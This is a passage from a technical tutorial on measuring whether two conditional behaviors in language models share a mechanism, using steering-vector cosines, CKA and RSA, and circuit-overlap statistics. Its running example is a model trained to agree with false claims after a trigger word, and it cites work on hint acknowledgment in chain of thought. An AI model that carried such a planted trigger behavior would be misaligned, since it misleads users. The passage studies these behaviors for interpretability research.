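Shuffling does not control for systematic similarities in how a researcher builds the vectors. Nguyen and colleagues studied models that receive a hint to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it. They wanted the models to mention the hint in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. One of their methods built a vector for each kind of hint by subtracting the average activation on templated answers that ignore the hint from the average on templated answers that acknowledge it. The average cosines between the vectors for four kinds of hint were 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the middle layers of three models.

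In the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, steering with these vectors had almost no effect, despite their high cosines. When Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from reasoning the model had written itself, the vectors for different hints no longer aligned consistently. The two sets of cosines are not fully comparable, because the second set compares vectors from different layers. Still, shared templates could explain much of the similarity in the first set. Comparing vectors for unrelated behaviors, built with the same prompt format, would show how much similarity the format produces.

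### Correcting for sampling noise

A direction estimated from a limited number of prompts is partly noise, which lowers the cosine between two behaviors' estimated directions even if their true directions are identical. The researcher can estimate this loss by checking how closely estimates of the same direction from different sets of prompts agree.

Let a and b be the directions she would obtain from unlimited prompts, and let a + e and b + f be the ones she measures. If the errors e and f are independent and average out to zero, they add nothing to the dot product on average. They do make both vectors longer. The observed cosine is therefore approximately

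cos(observed) = cos(a, b) × √(R_A R_B),

where

R_A = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e‖²)

and R_B has the same form. R_A is the reliability of A's direction, meaning the cosine she would expect between it and a second measurement from the same number of new prompts.

She usually has no second set of prompts, but the split halves from the previous section can take its place. With half the data, the squared length of the error doubles, so the expected cosine between the halves is

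r_A = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + 2‖e‖²).

Solving this for ‖e‖² and substituting into the formula for R_A gives

R_A = 2r_A / (1 + r_A).

Statisticians call this the Spearman–Brown formula.

In the running example, suppose the researcher has retrained A to match B's weaker effect, and both behaviors have a split-half cosine of 0.64. The reliability of each full-sample direction is 2(0.64)/1.64 = 0.78, so √(R_A R_B) is also 0.78, and the observed cosine of 0.40 is corrected to 0.40/0.78 = 0.51. If she had left A at full strength, its split-half cosine might have been 0.96, giving a reliability of 0.98. An observed cosine of 0.40 would then be corrected to 0.46.

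The correction becomes unstable as the directions become noisier. The following values all start from an observed cosine of 0.40 and assume that both behaviors are equally noisy:

| Split-half cosine | Full-sample reliability | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

No true cosine can be 1.20. Such a value means that the estimates are too noisy or that the errors are not independent.

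Braun drew random subsets from a set of 500 prompt pairs and compared the direction from each subset with the direction from all 500. For most of the 36 behaviors, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9, and 150 were enough for a cosine above 0.95. These figures overstate the reliability because the 500 pairs include the subset. Under the noise model above, if the direction from 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.90 with the direction from all 500, the directions from two separate sets of 100 would have a cosine of only about 0.76.

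Braun also found that directions for easily steered behaviors stabilized with fewer prompts, so a weak natural behavior may need more prompts than a strong planted one before its direction stabilizes.

The errors for A and B are independent only if they come from different material. In the running example, the same false claims appear in both sets of prompts, so an unusual claim about the heart could shift both directions the same way. Using different claims for A and B avoids this. The two halves for each behavior should also contain different claims, or the split-half cosine will be too high and the correction too small.

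Even a careful split misses noise that all the prompts share. If every prompt for B uses the same sentence structure, the directions from both halves will include whatever that structure adds. The researcher should report the split-half correction alongside the ceiling across wordings. She should also check that the uncorrected cosine exceeds its floor before correcting it, because the correction also enlarges accidental similarity.

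### Choosing an inner product

Cosine similarity depends on the scale of each coordinate in the activation space. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Measuring the first coordinate in units one-third as large changes them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Rotating the space leaves every cosine unchanged.

A neural network's choice of units is partly arbitrary. Leaving aside a transformer's rescaling steps, one could stretch the residual stream and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it without changing the model's outputs. The ordinary cosine also gives every coordinate equal weight, even though later layers may depend heavily on some combinations of coordinates and ignore others.

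A more general formula makes the choice explicit:

cos_G(a, b) = aᵀGb / √((aᵀGa)(bᵀGb)).

The matrix G sets how much each direction counts. The ordinary cosine uses the identity matrix for G, but one alternative is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This choice, called whitening, gives less weight to directions along which activations vary strongly, which otherwise make the random floor too easy to exceed. Estimating the covariance matrix requires many activations from ordinary text, because a few hundred prompts cannot determine the variation in 4,096 dimensions.

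Accounting for variance can change the results considerably. Braun measured how well each of 36 behaviors separated from its opposite along the difference-of-means vector and along a direction that corrects for the variance within each group. The two measures did not correlate significantly across behaviors.

Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which the output layer uses to score each token. For two directions added just before the output layer, the resulting cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between their changes to the token scores. Two behaviors that raise the scores of the same tokens will therefore look similar, even if large parts of their directions have no effect on the scores.

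The causal inner product is less suitable for comparing directions from earlier layers because it is based on the output layer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for simple tasks such as forming the past tense. Some of these vectors, when added at early layers, made the model perform the task correctly more than 90% of the time. But when Nadaf passed the vectors directly through the output layer, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated to the right answers. Later layers had to transform the signal before the output layer could use it. The causal inner product could therefore miss much of what two such vectors have in common.

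No choice of G is correct for every stage. The researcher can compute the ordinary and whitened cosines, and the causal cosine for the producing stage. Each needs its own floor and ceiling, because 0.40 under one inner product is not comparable with 0.40 under another. When the behaviors are in different models, a flexible map fitted between the two activation spaces can add a component along the target model's own direction to any direction it maps, even a random one. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) therefore made their mapped random directions orthogonal to the target model's own direction in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

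### Does cosine predict causal effects?

If two behaviors have similar directions, we might expect steering toward one to bring out the other. Raj tested this with seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each model toward one behavior and used two-option questions to measure the change in the probability of choosing the answer that showed another behavior. The steering vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at the layer being steered. With 42 ordered pairs of behaviors, seven depths and four models, this gave 1,176 measurements.

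The rank correlation between cosine and effect averaged 0.29 over the 28 combinations of model and depth. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. To test whether 0.29 could be due to chance, Raj reassigned the names of the seven behaviors in all 5,040 possible ways. No other assignment produced as high a correlation, so the p-value is 1/5,040. The correlation was positive in every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37.

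When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore gave some information about whether steering toward one behavior would raise or lower another, but almost none about how much. This may be partly because most of the effects were small. The average change in probability was 0.036 at the depth with the largest effects and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others, so measurement noise could have obscured a relationship between the sizes.

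There is also a mathematical reason to expect a weak relationship. For a small push along a vector v, the change in behavior B is approximately g · v, where g points in the direction that increases B fastest. Suppose v_A and v_B have length one and a cosine of c. Then v_A equals c times v_B plus a remainder w at right angles to v_B, and pushing along v_A changes B by

c(g · v_B) + g · w.

The first term is the effect of B's own vector multiplied by the cosine. If pushing along v_B raises B by 20 percentage points and the cosine is 0.40, the first term contributes 8 points. The uncorrected cosine applies here because the researcher steers with the vectors she measured, including their noise. The cosine gives no information about the second term, which could double the first term's contribution or cancel it. The second term can also make steering toward A affect B more than steering toward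 B affects A, even though the cosine is the same in both directions.

Nadaf studied a narrower question, whether cosine similarity predicts how well a function vector works when the same task is worded differently. The study covered 12 tasks, with eight prompt templates for each, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each ordered pair of templates for a task, Nadaf built a vector from the first and used it to steer the model on the second, for a total of 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. The correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy on the second template ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across models.

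A preliminary study had found a much stronger negative correlation of −0.57, which would suggest that more similar vectors transfer less well. But it covered only three tasks, and steering barely worked on two of them. Differences in task difficulty can create such a correlation even when greater similarity helps within every task, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. In a hypothetical example, vectors for an easy task have cosines between 0.50 and 0.70 and transfer with 80% to 90% accuracy. Vectors for a hard task have cosines between 0.85 and 0.95 but reach only 2% to 6%, because the model can't do the task under any wording. Even if more similar pairs transfer slightly better within each task, pooling the tasks produces a negative correlation.

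To remove this confound, Nadaf first predicted accuracy from the task alone and then added the cosine as a second predictor. The task explained 40% to 59% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. How well a vector steered on the template it came from was a better predictor, and correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with the vector's accuracy on other templates.

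This analysis attributes to the task whatever the task and cosine explain jointly, so it measures only what the cosine adds once the task is known. Nadaf also compared different wordings of one task, whereas A and B are different behaviors. The result is most relevant to the ceiling, because it suggests that two vectors for the same behavior can differ in direction without differing much in effect. Raj's and Nadaf's studies are both single-author preprints, and their results may not hold for models much larger than the ones they tested, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

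Zeng and colleagues found a somewhat closer relationship in three models that generate text and images with shared weights, the largest of which has 34 billion parameters. They built one set of directions for concepts such as emotion, age and color from text, and another set for the same concepts from images. They steered image generation with the text directions and text generation with the image directions. They scored each transfer by dividing its effect by the effect of the direction built from the same kind of data as the output.

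Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and this score was 0.38, and the Pearson correlation was 0.22. The relationship varied widely, reaching 0.76 for text directions applied to images in UniAR. It was strongest where the comparison direction steered well, so unreliable denominators in the score may have weakened it elsewhere. In Emu3.5, the largest model, the text and image directions had cosines near zero for every concept except color, but the text directions still steered images about as well as the image directions, which had weak effects.

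Nguyen and colleagues found mismatches of both kinds between cosine similarity and steering effects. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for acknowledging a hint on two sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.04, yet steering with the vector from the first set also increased acknowledgment on the second. The two vectors came from layers 3 and 10, which could explain part of the low cosine. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

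A low cosine is weak evidence that two behaviors have separate mechanisms. In work that Nadaf cites, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behavior. A high cosine is better evidence that two behaviors share something, provided it exceeds a strict baseline. To learn whether the shared part causes either behavior, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on each behavior.

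## Comparing whole sets of activations

A single direction can leave out much of how a behavior works. For example, after "Velmora" the model may agree readily with some false claims and resist others, but averaging over the claims removes this pattern. Measures of representational similarity instead keep one activation vector per prompt and compare how two sets of vectors arrange the prompts relative to one another.

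### RSA and CKA

To use these measures, the researcher records the activations for N prompts at one layer and token position and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. Each column of X is one of the D dimensions of the residual stream. A second matrix Y holds the activations to compare with X. In the standard setting that Klabunde and colleagues describe, both matrices hold activations for the same inputs, taken from two networks or from two layers of one network.

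Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of rows in X, which gives 19,900 distances for 200 prompts. She does the same for Y and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that prompts close together in X tend to be close together in Y.

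Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). As *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts, they found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, whereas several earlier measures could not. The calculation has three steps:

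1. Center each matrix by subtracting its average row from every row.
2. Compute the N × N tables of dot products between rows, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine similarity between the two.

The result simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is linear CKA, the most common version, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

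Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances are unchanged by rotating or reflecting the activation space, adding the same vector to every row, or scaling all dimensions equally. Both measures can therefore compare separately trained models, whose coordinates do not correspond. When A and B are in the same model, the coordinates do correspond, so ignoring rotations discards evidence. For example, if A pushes activations along one direction and B pushes them by the same amounts along a perpendicular direction, CKA is 1 although the cosine similarity between the directions is 0. CKA is also 1 if B pushes in the opposite direction from A.

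Procrustes distance rotates X to fit Y as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, so it ignores differences in rotation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of X's columns that correlate strongly with weighted sums of Y's columns. It ignores any invertible linear change to the activations, including stretching some directions more than others. CCA is therefore useless when dimensions outnumber prompts, as with 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts, because it gives any two matrices of full rank a perfect match.

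CKA has a milder form of this problem. With N prompts and D dimensions, two unrelated random matrices have a CKA of roughly D/(N + D), which is 0.95 for 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, so the CKA of unrelated activations is usually lower, about 0.17 if they effectively vary in 40 dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that fixes this problem and can take negative values. The researcher should use that version whenever she has fewer prompts than dimensions.

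### Pairing the prompts

A researcher comparing two networks can give both the same sentences, so the fifth row of X corresponds to the fifth row of Y. Two conditional behaviors have different triggers, so their prompts cannot be identical. The researcher must decide which prompt for behavior A to pair with which prompt for behavior B, and that decision affects the score.

For the two kinds of agreement in the running example, she could pair prompts that contain the same claim:

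- "Velmora. The human heart has five chambers."
- "I am a cardiologist. The human heart has five chambers."

She could also pair a claim about the heart with a different medical claim, or pair claims at random. Suppose the activations have only two components, with equal variance, one for the claim's field and one for the particular claim within that field. With many prompts, CKA is 1 for identical claims, 0.5 for different claims from the same field, and about 0 for random pairs, even though the model and its two behaviors are the same in all three cases. The cosine between difference-of-means vectors doesn't have this problem, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the prompts.

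For some behaviors, there is no natural way to pair the prompts. If A is agreeing with false claims after a marker and B is giving Canadian users temperatures in Celsius, no weather question corresponds to a particular false claim about the heart. The researcher could put the marker and a mention of Canada before the same set of neutral questions, but the model might then show neither behavior.

The choice of prompts matters even when the pairing is obvious. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on another. The models' training objective strongly influenced this consistency, while their architecture and size mattered less. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with a second set of claims.

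### How shared content hides a difference

Pairing identical claims creates CKA's main weakness for this purpose. Most of the variation in the activations may come from the claims, which both sets of prompts share, and little from the conditional behaviors.

Suppose each matrix has two columns. The first column, s, represents the content of the claim and is the same in X and Y. The second column of X, p, represents how strongly the marker affects the model on each claim, while the second column of Y, q, represents how strongly the statement of expertise does. Let s have variance 1, let p and q each have variance 0.09, and let all three be uncorrelated. Dividing by the number of prompts, which cancels in the final ratio, gives

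XᵀX = YᵀY = diag(1, 0.09) and XᵀY = diag(1, 0),

where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal and all others are zero. Therefore

CKA = 1² / (1² + 0.09²) = 1/1.0081 = 0.992.

CKA gives a near-perfect score of 0.992 even though the private components, which carry the two conditional behaviors, have nothing in common. These components have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 1 for the shared component, but they barely affect the score because CKA squares the variances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) writes CKA more generally as a sum of overlaps between components that gives more weight to those with larger variance.

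Other measures vary in how much they hide the difference. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA squares the strength of each shared component, while Procrustes comparisons use the strength itself. The table below gives results for the example at different levels of private variance. For Procrustes, it uses the cosine similarity between the centered matrices after the best rotation, which puts it on the same scale as CKA.

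| Variance of each private component | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.992 | 0.917 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

CCA finds one perfect match and one complete mismatch in every row, because it ignores the size of each component. Ignoring size suits this example, but in real activations it gives tiny, noisy components as much weight as important ones. RSA has the same weakness as CKA. If the components are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation between squared distances in X and Y is also 0.992.

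The problem may be worse in language models than in this example. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the representations of models such as BERT often have a few dimensions with much higher mean and variance than the rest. Those dimensions can dominate a similarity score even if they are unrelated to the behavior. A few unusual prompts can also distort CKA, since the score is sensitive to moving a small subset of the rows.

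The researcher can check for this problem by computing CKA between A's off prompts and B's off prompts, using the same claims. In the example, both sets of off activations contain only s, so their CKA is 1. Neither behavior occurs on the off prompts, yet their CKA is slightly higher than the 0.992 for the on prompts, so the 0.992 is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Comparing on-minus-off differences

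A better approach is to remove the shared content before comparing. For each claim, the researcher subtracts the off activation from the on activation:

Δ_A = X(on) − X(off) and Δ_B = Y(on) − Y(off).

In the example, this leaves only p for A and only q for B. Since p and q are uncorrelated, CKA(Δ_A, Δ_B) is 0, as it should be.

This correction requires a matched off prompt for every on prompt, and it makes the comparison noisier. Subtraction removes the large, stable part of the activations but adds the accidental variation from the on and off prompts. Suppose p and q were identical, so that the true score was 1, but each activation had independent accidental variation with variance 0.045 along the same component. The signal and the noise in each difference would both have variance 0.09. The correlation between Δ_A and Δ_B would be 0.5, and CKA, which equals the squared correlation when there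 is only one component, would be 0.25. The researcher therefore needs a ceiling from split halves or repeated wordings here too. The halves should use different wordings of the same claims, so that the rows still correspond.

CKA also loses the average effect, because its first step subtracts the average row of Δ_A, which is the difference-of-means vector from the previous section. If "Velmora" shifts the activations by the same vector for every claim, nothing remains to compare. Skipping the centering doesn't help, because any two constant shifts then score exactly 1, even if they are at right angles. CKA on differences tests whether the effects of the marker and the statement of expertise vary across claims in similar ways, while the cosine compares their average effects.

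When both behaviors are in the same model, the researcher can avoid these losses by comparing the differences without centering or rotating them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th rows of Δ_A and Δ_B, the score is

Σ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / √(Σ ‖aᵢ‖² · Σ ‖bᵢ‖²).

This is the cosine similarity between the two whole matrices. It keeps the average effect, the direction and the sign, but it still depends on the pairing and cannot compare models with different coordinates.

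### Representation and function

Even a perfect measure of similarity between activations may reveal little about what a network does with them. A survey by Klabunde and colleagues concludes that representational measures generally cannot be expected to correlate with functional measures, which compare outputs. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference, but networks with different representations can still behave the same way.

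Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how far the two can separate in a simple kind of network. (This is a different Braun from the author of the steering-vector study.) The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps:

h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h,

where x is the input, h is the hidden representation and ŷ is the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h but leaves every output the same. For instance, suppose the hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance. If one unit's activations become ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the outputs don't change, but the CKA between the old and new representations is only 0.20.

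Conversely, changing W₂ alone changes the network's function without affecting h. Braun and colleagues described the complete set of weights that solve a given task and found that most of this set allows almost arbitrary representations. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. When they let the weights drift randomly among such solutions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function.

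They then looked for a requirement that would tie representation to function. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, but robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, because the latter depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how that product is split between the two layers. Errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when W₂ is large, so both are small in the most robust network. Braun and colleagues proved that all networks that are optimal in this sense have the same table of dot products between hidden representations, which the task and its training data fully determine.

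It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Braun and colleagues showed similar freedom in a small nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted labels on the training set. They also suggest that ordinary training may favor solutions that are robust to weight noise, but they did not test this in transformers.

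Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity. In their definition, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input X:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

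Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about the input X once Z₁ is known. If neither representation adds information about X to the other, both are equally good for reconstructing the input. Functional similarity replaces X with the answer to a particular task. If the input fully determines that answer, two representations with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The reverse is false, because two representations can both contain the answer but keep different irrelevant details.

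The two results are compatible because Braun and colleagues use "function" differently from Almudévar and Ortega. Braun and colleagues use it to mean what a network's own output layer computes, while Almudévar and Ortega's functional similarity concerns what a suitable output layer could compute from the representation. Two networks with identical hidden layers but different W₂ have different functions in Braun and colleagues' sense but are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's. Both groups agree that networks with the same function can have different representations.

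Notions of representational similarity also differ. Stretching one hidden unit changes the distances that RSA measures, but it loses no information, so the original and stretched representations are equivalent under Almudévar and Ortega's definition. Almudévar and Ortega also develop a practical version that limits the functions used to predict one representation from the other, for example to rotations and uniform scaling. Under that limit, the stretched representation is no longer equivalent to the original.

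The information-based result is of limited use for comparing two conditional behaviors, because an activation may contain information about both the marker and the user's expertise even if the model uses only one of them. The guarantee also requires perfect similarity. In the 0.992 example, a linear prediction from Y recovers 92% of X's total variance but nothing about p, the part that matters for behavior A.

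Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 vision models, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that one network's later layers could work almost as well with the other network's representation also approached 1. In simple fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked a score for how well each representation could reconstruct the other, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. The study didn't include transformers.

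### How well the measures detect known differences

Benchmarks test similarity measures on networks with known differences. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures in six tests covering language, vision and graph data. No measure did consistently well. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks.

The test closest to the problem of conditional behaviors involved shortcuts. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They trained one group of models on each version of the data and checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation. In the published examples, CKA scored 1.00 for a vision model and a graph network but only 0.38 for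 BERT on movie reviews. Three measures that compare each input's nearest neighbors did best on BERT but reached only 0.64.

CKA could therefore rank first for language and still perform poorly on the question that matters here, whether two models rely on the same feature. The BERT result comes from one dataset and from the last layer before the classifier, so earlier layers might separate the groups better. The benchmark also compared separately trained models on identical inputs. Even if a measure did well there, one would still have to choose a pairing to compare two behaviors in one model.

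## Counting shared features, attention heads and circuits

A researcher can count the parts two behaviors share without deciding which prompts for behavior A to pair with which prompts for behavior B, as she had to when comparing whole sets of activations. She lists the parts that matter for each behavior separately, then counts how many appear on both lists. The parts can be attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, SAE features or connections between components. The count depends on which kind of part she chooses, how she ranks the parts and where she cuts off the ranking.

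### Finding the parts of each behavior

Activation patching is the most direct way to rank attention heads. In the running example, the researcher patches one head at a time from a "Tolmera" prompt into the matching "Velmora" prompt, records how much the probability of agreement falls, and averages over prompts. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so 200 prompt pairs require about 205,000 runs.

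Attribution methods estimate all these effects at once. For a prompt x, its counterpart x′ and a component with activation a, the basic estimate is

(a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a,

where L is the log-probability of the answer that shows the behavior. The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how quickly L changes as the activation changes, so the product predicts the effect of patching as if the relationship were a straight line. The prediction is poor if the gradient happens to be near zero at the starting point but a larger change would matter.

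Li and Subramani used two refinements in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network.

The same methods can score edges, the paths by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is then the set of highest-scoring edges. Two behaviors may use the same heads but connect them differently, in which case they share more heads than edges.

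Researchers often select SAE features by their activity. For example, they might keep every feature that fires on at least 80% of the on prompts and at most 5% of the off prompts. This finds features that detect the on prompts, but many of these features in the Gaperon models had no causal effect on the output.

Selecting heads by what they attend to carries the same risk. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". At the end of the prompt, some heads attend mainly to the correct name, so they look responsible for the answer. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating the top five such heads lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, while ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it by 0.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, ablating the top five raised accuracy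 by 7 points. A researcher who compared behaviors by attention pattern alone would have counted Pythia's heads as part of the mechanism.

### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|.

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose the researcher finds 10 heads for A and 10 for B, and 5 appear on both lists. The two lists contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

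If B's 10 heads were drawn at random from 1,024, each of A's 10 heads would have a 10/1,024 chance of being among them. The expected overlap would be 10 × 10/1,024, or about 0.1 head. The probability of sharing five or more would be roughly 1 in 150 million.

More generally, if each list contains a fraction q of all parts, random lists share about q² of the parts, and together they cover 2q − q². The chance level of the index is therefore about

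q / (2 − q).

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits that each contained 5% of a model's edges. The formula gives 0.05/1.95 = 0.026, which matches the value they report for random sets of edges.

This chance level is usually too low, because some parts matter for almost everything a model does. If A's and B's heads both come from a pool of 40 broadly useful heads, they will share 2.5 on average even if the choice within the pool is random, which raises the expected index from 0.005 to 0.14.

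Mixing component types can raise the floor much further. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to select 10% of these components, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 of the 26 blocks share at least 20, so their index is at least 20/26 = 0.77, even if the behaviors are unrelated. The formula above would put the floor at 0.05. Random sets should therefore contain the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the real ones. Comparing several pairs of unrelated behaviors gives a stricter floor.

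A single index may also not show which stages two behaviors share. Suppose that, for both A and B, four of the 10 heads detect the condition, three carry the signal and three produce the answer. If the five shared heads are two that carry the signal and all three that produce the answer, the index is 0 for detecting, 2/4 = 0.50 for carrying and 3/3 = 1 for producing. The researcher learns more from these three numbers than from the overall 0.33, provided she assigned the heads to stages before comparing the lists.

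### Cutoffs and causal weights

The researcher could have kept five heads or 50 instead of 10. With invented rankings for A and B, the index might change as follows:

| Heads kept for each behavior | Heads shared | Jaccard index | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 75 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

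The index rises at first because A's most important heads are only moderately important for B, and vice versa. It then falls as the lists fill with heads that barely matter to either behavior, and finally rises to 1 because both lists contain every head. She should report the whole curve beside its chance level, since different rows could support different conclusions.

The overlap that Li and Subramani measured similarly depends on a second cutoff. They found a circuit for each example of a task and kept only the parts that recurred in a set share of the examples. With RelP, the average overlap between different tasks' circuits was about 0.38 when the cutoff was half of the examples and nearly zero when it was all of them.

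A difference in length between the two lists also limits how high the index can be. If A has 10 heads and all of them are among B's 40, the index is only 0.25. The researcher should therefore also report what share of each list appears in the other, here 100% of A's and 25% of B's. With some search methods, the length isn't fixed in advance. When Kumar and colleagues allowed their search to keep up to 40 components, it returned a single component in four of 15 settings and all the candidates in four others. The index for a one-component circuit and a 40-component circuit is at most 0.025.

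Weighting each head by its causal effect makes the comparison less sensitive to the cutoff. Let αᵢ be head i's share of the total effect on A, and βᵢ its share of the total effect on B. The weighted index is

J_w = Σ min(αᵢ, βᵢ) / Σ max(αᵢ, βᵢ).

Suppose the five shared heads each account for 18% of the effect on each behavior, or 90% in total. The weighted index is 0.90/1.10 = 0.82. If they each account for only 2%, it is 0.10/1.90 = 0.05. The unweighted index is 0.33 in both cases. Adding a head with a tiny effect hardly changes the weighted index, although hundreds of small, noisy estimates can still add up. The formula also assumes that all effects have the same sign. A head that promotes A and suppresses B should not count as shared, so the researcher should compare promoting and suppressing heads separately.

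However, the effect of ablating heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Xu's tests on Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that attended to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating five that attended to the other name lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26-point drop expected from adding the separate effects. Weights from one-at-a-time tests can therefore understate the importance of heads that compensate for each other.

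A circuit may depend more on the attribution method than on the behavior. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same tasks in the same models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. A researcher who took A's circuit from one publication and B's from another could mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

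### The size of the parts

Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two behaviors could use the same block without sharing any neurons. Li and Subramani tested how much this matters in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, the name task that Xu used, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

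For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. They did this once for heads and MLP blocks and once for individual neurons, then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. The results with EAP-IG were:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
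| Jaccard index between different tasks | 0.56 on average | At most 0.19, except for the two ARC sets (0.35 to 0.56) |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable within a task but hardly specific to it. Ablating the circuit for addition damaged performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. RelP gave the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 26.8 points for neuron circuits.

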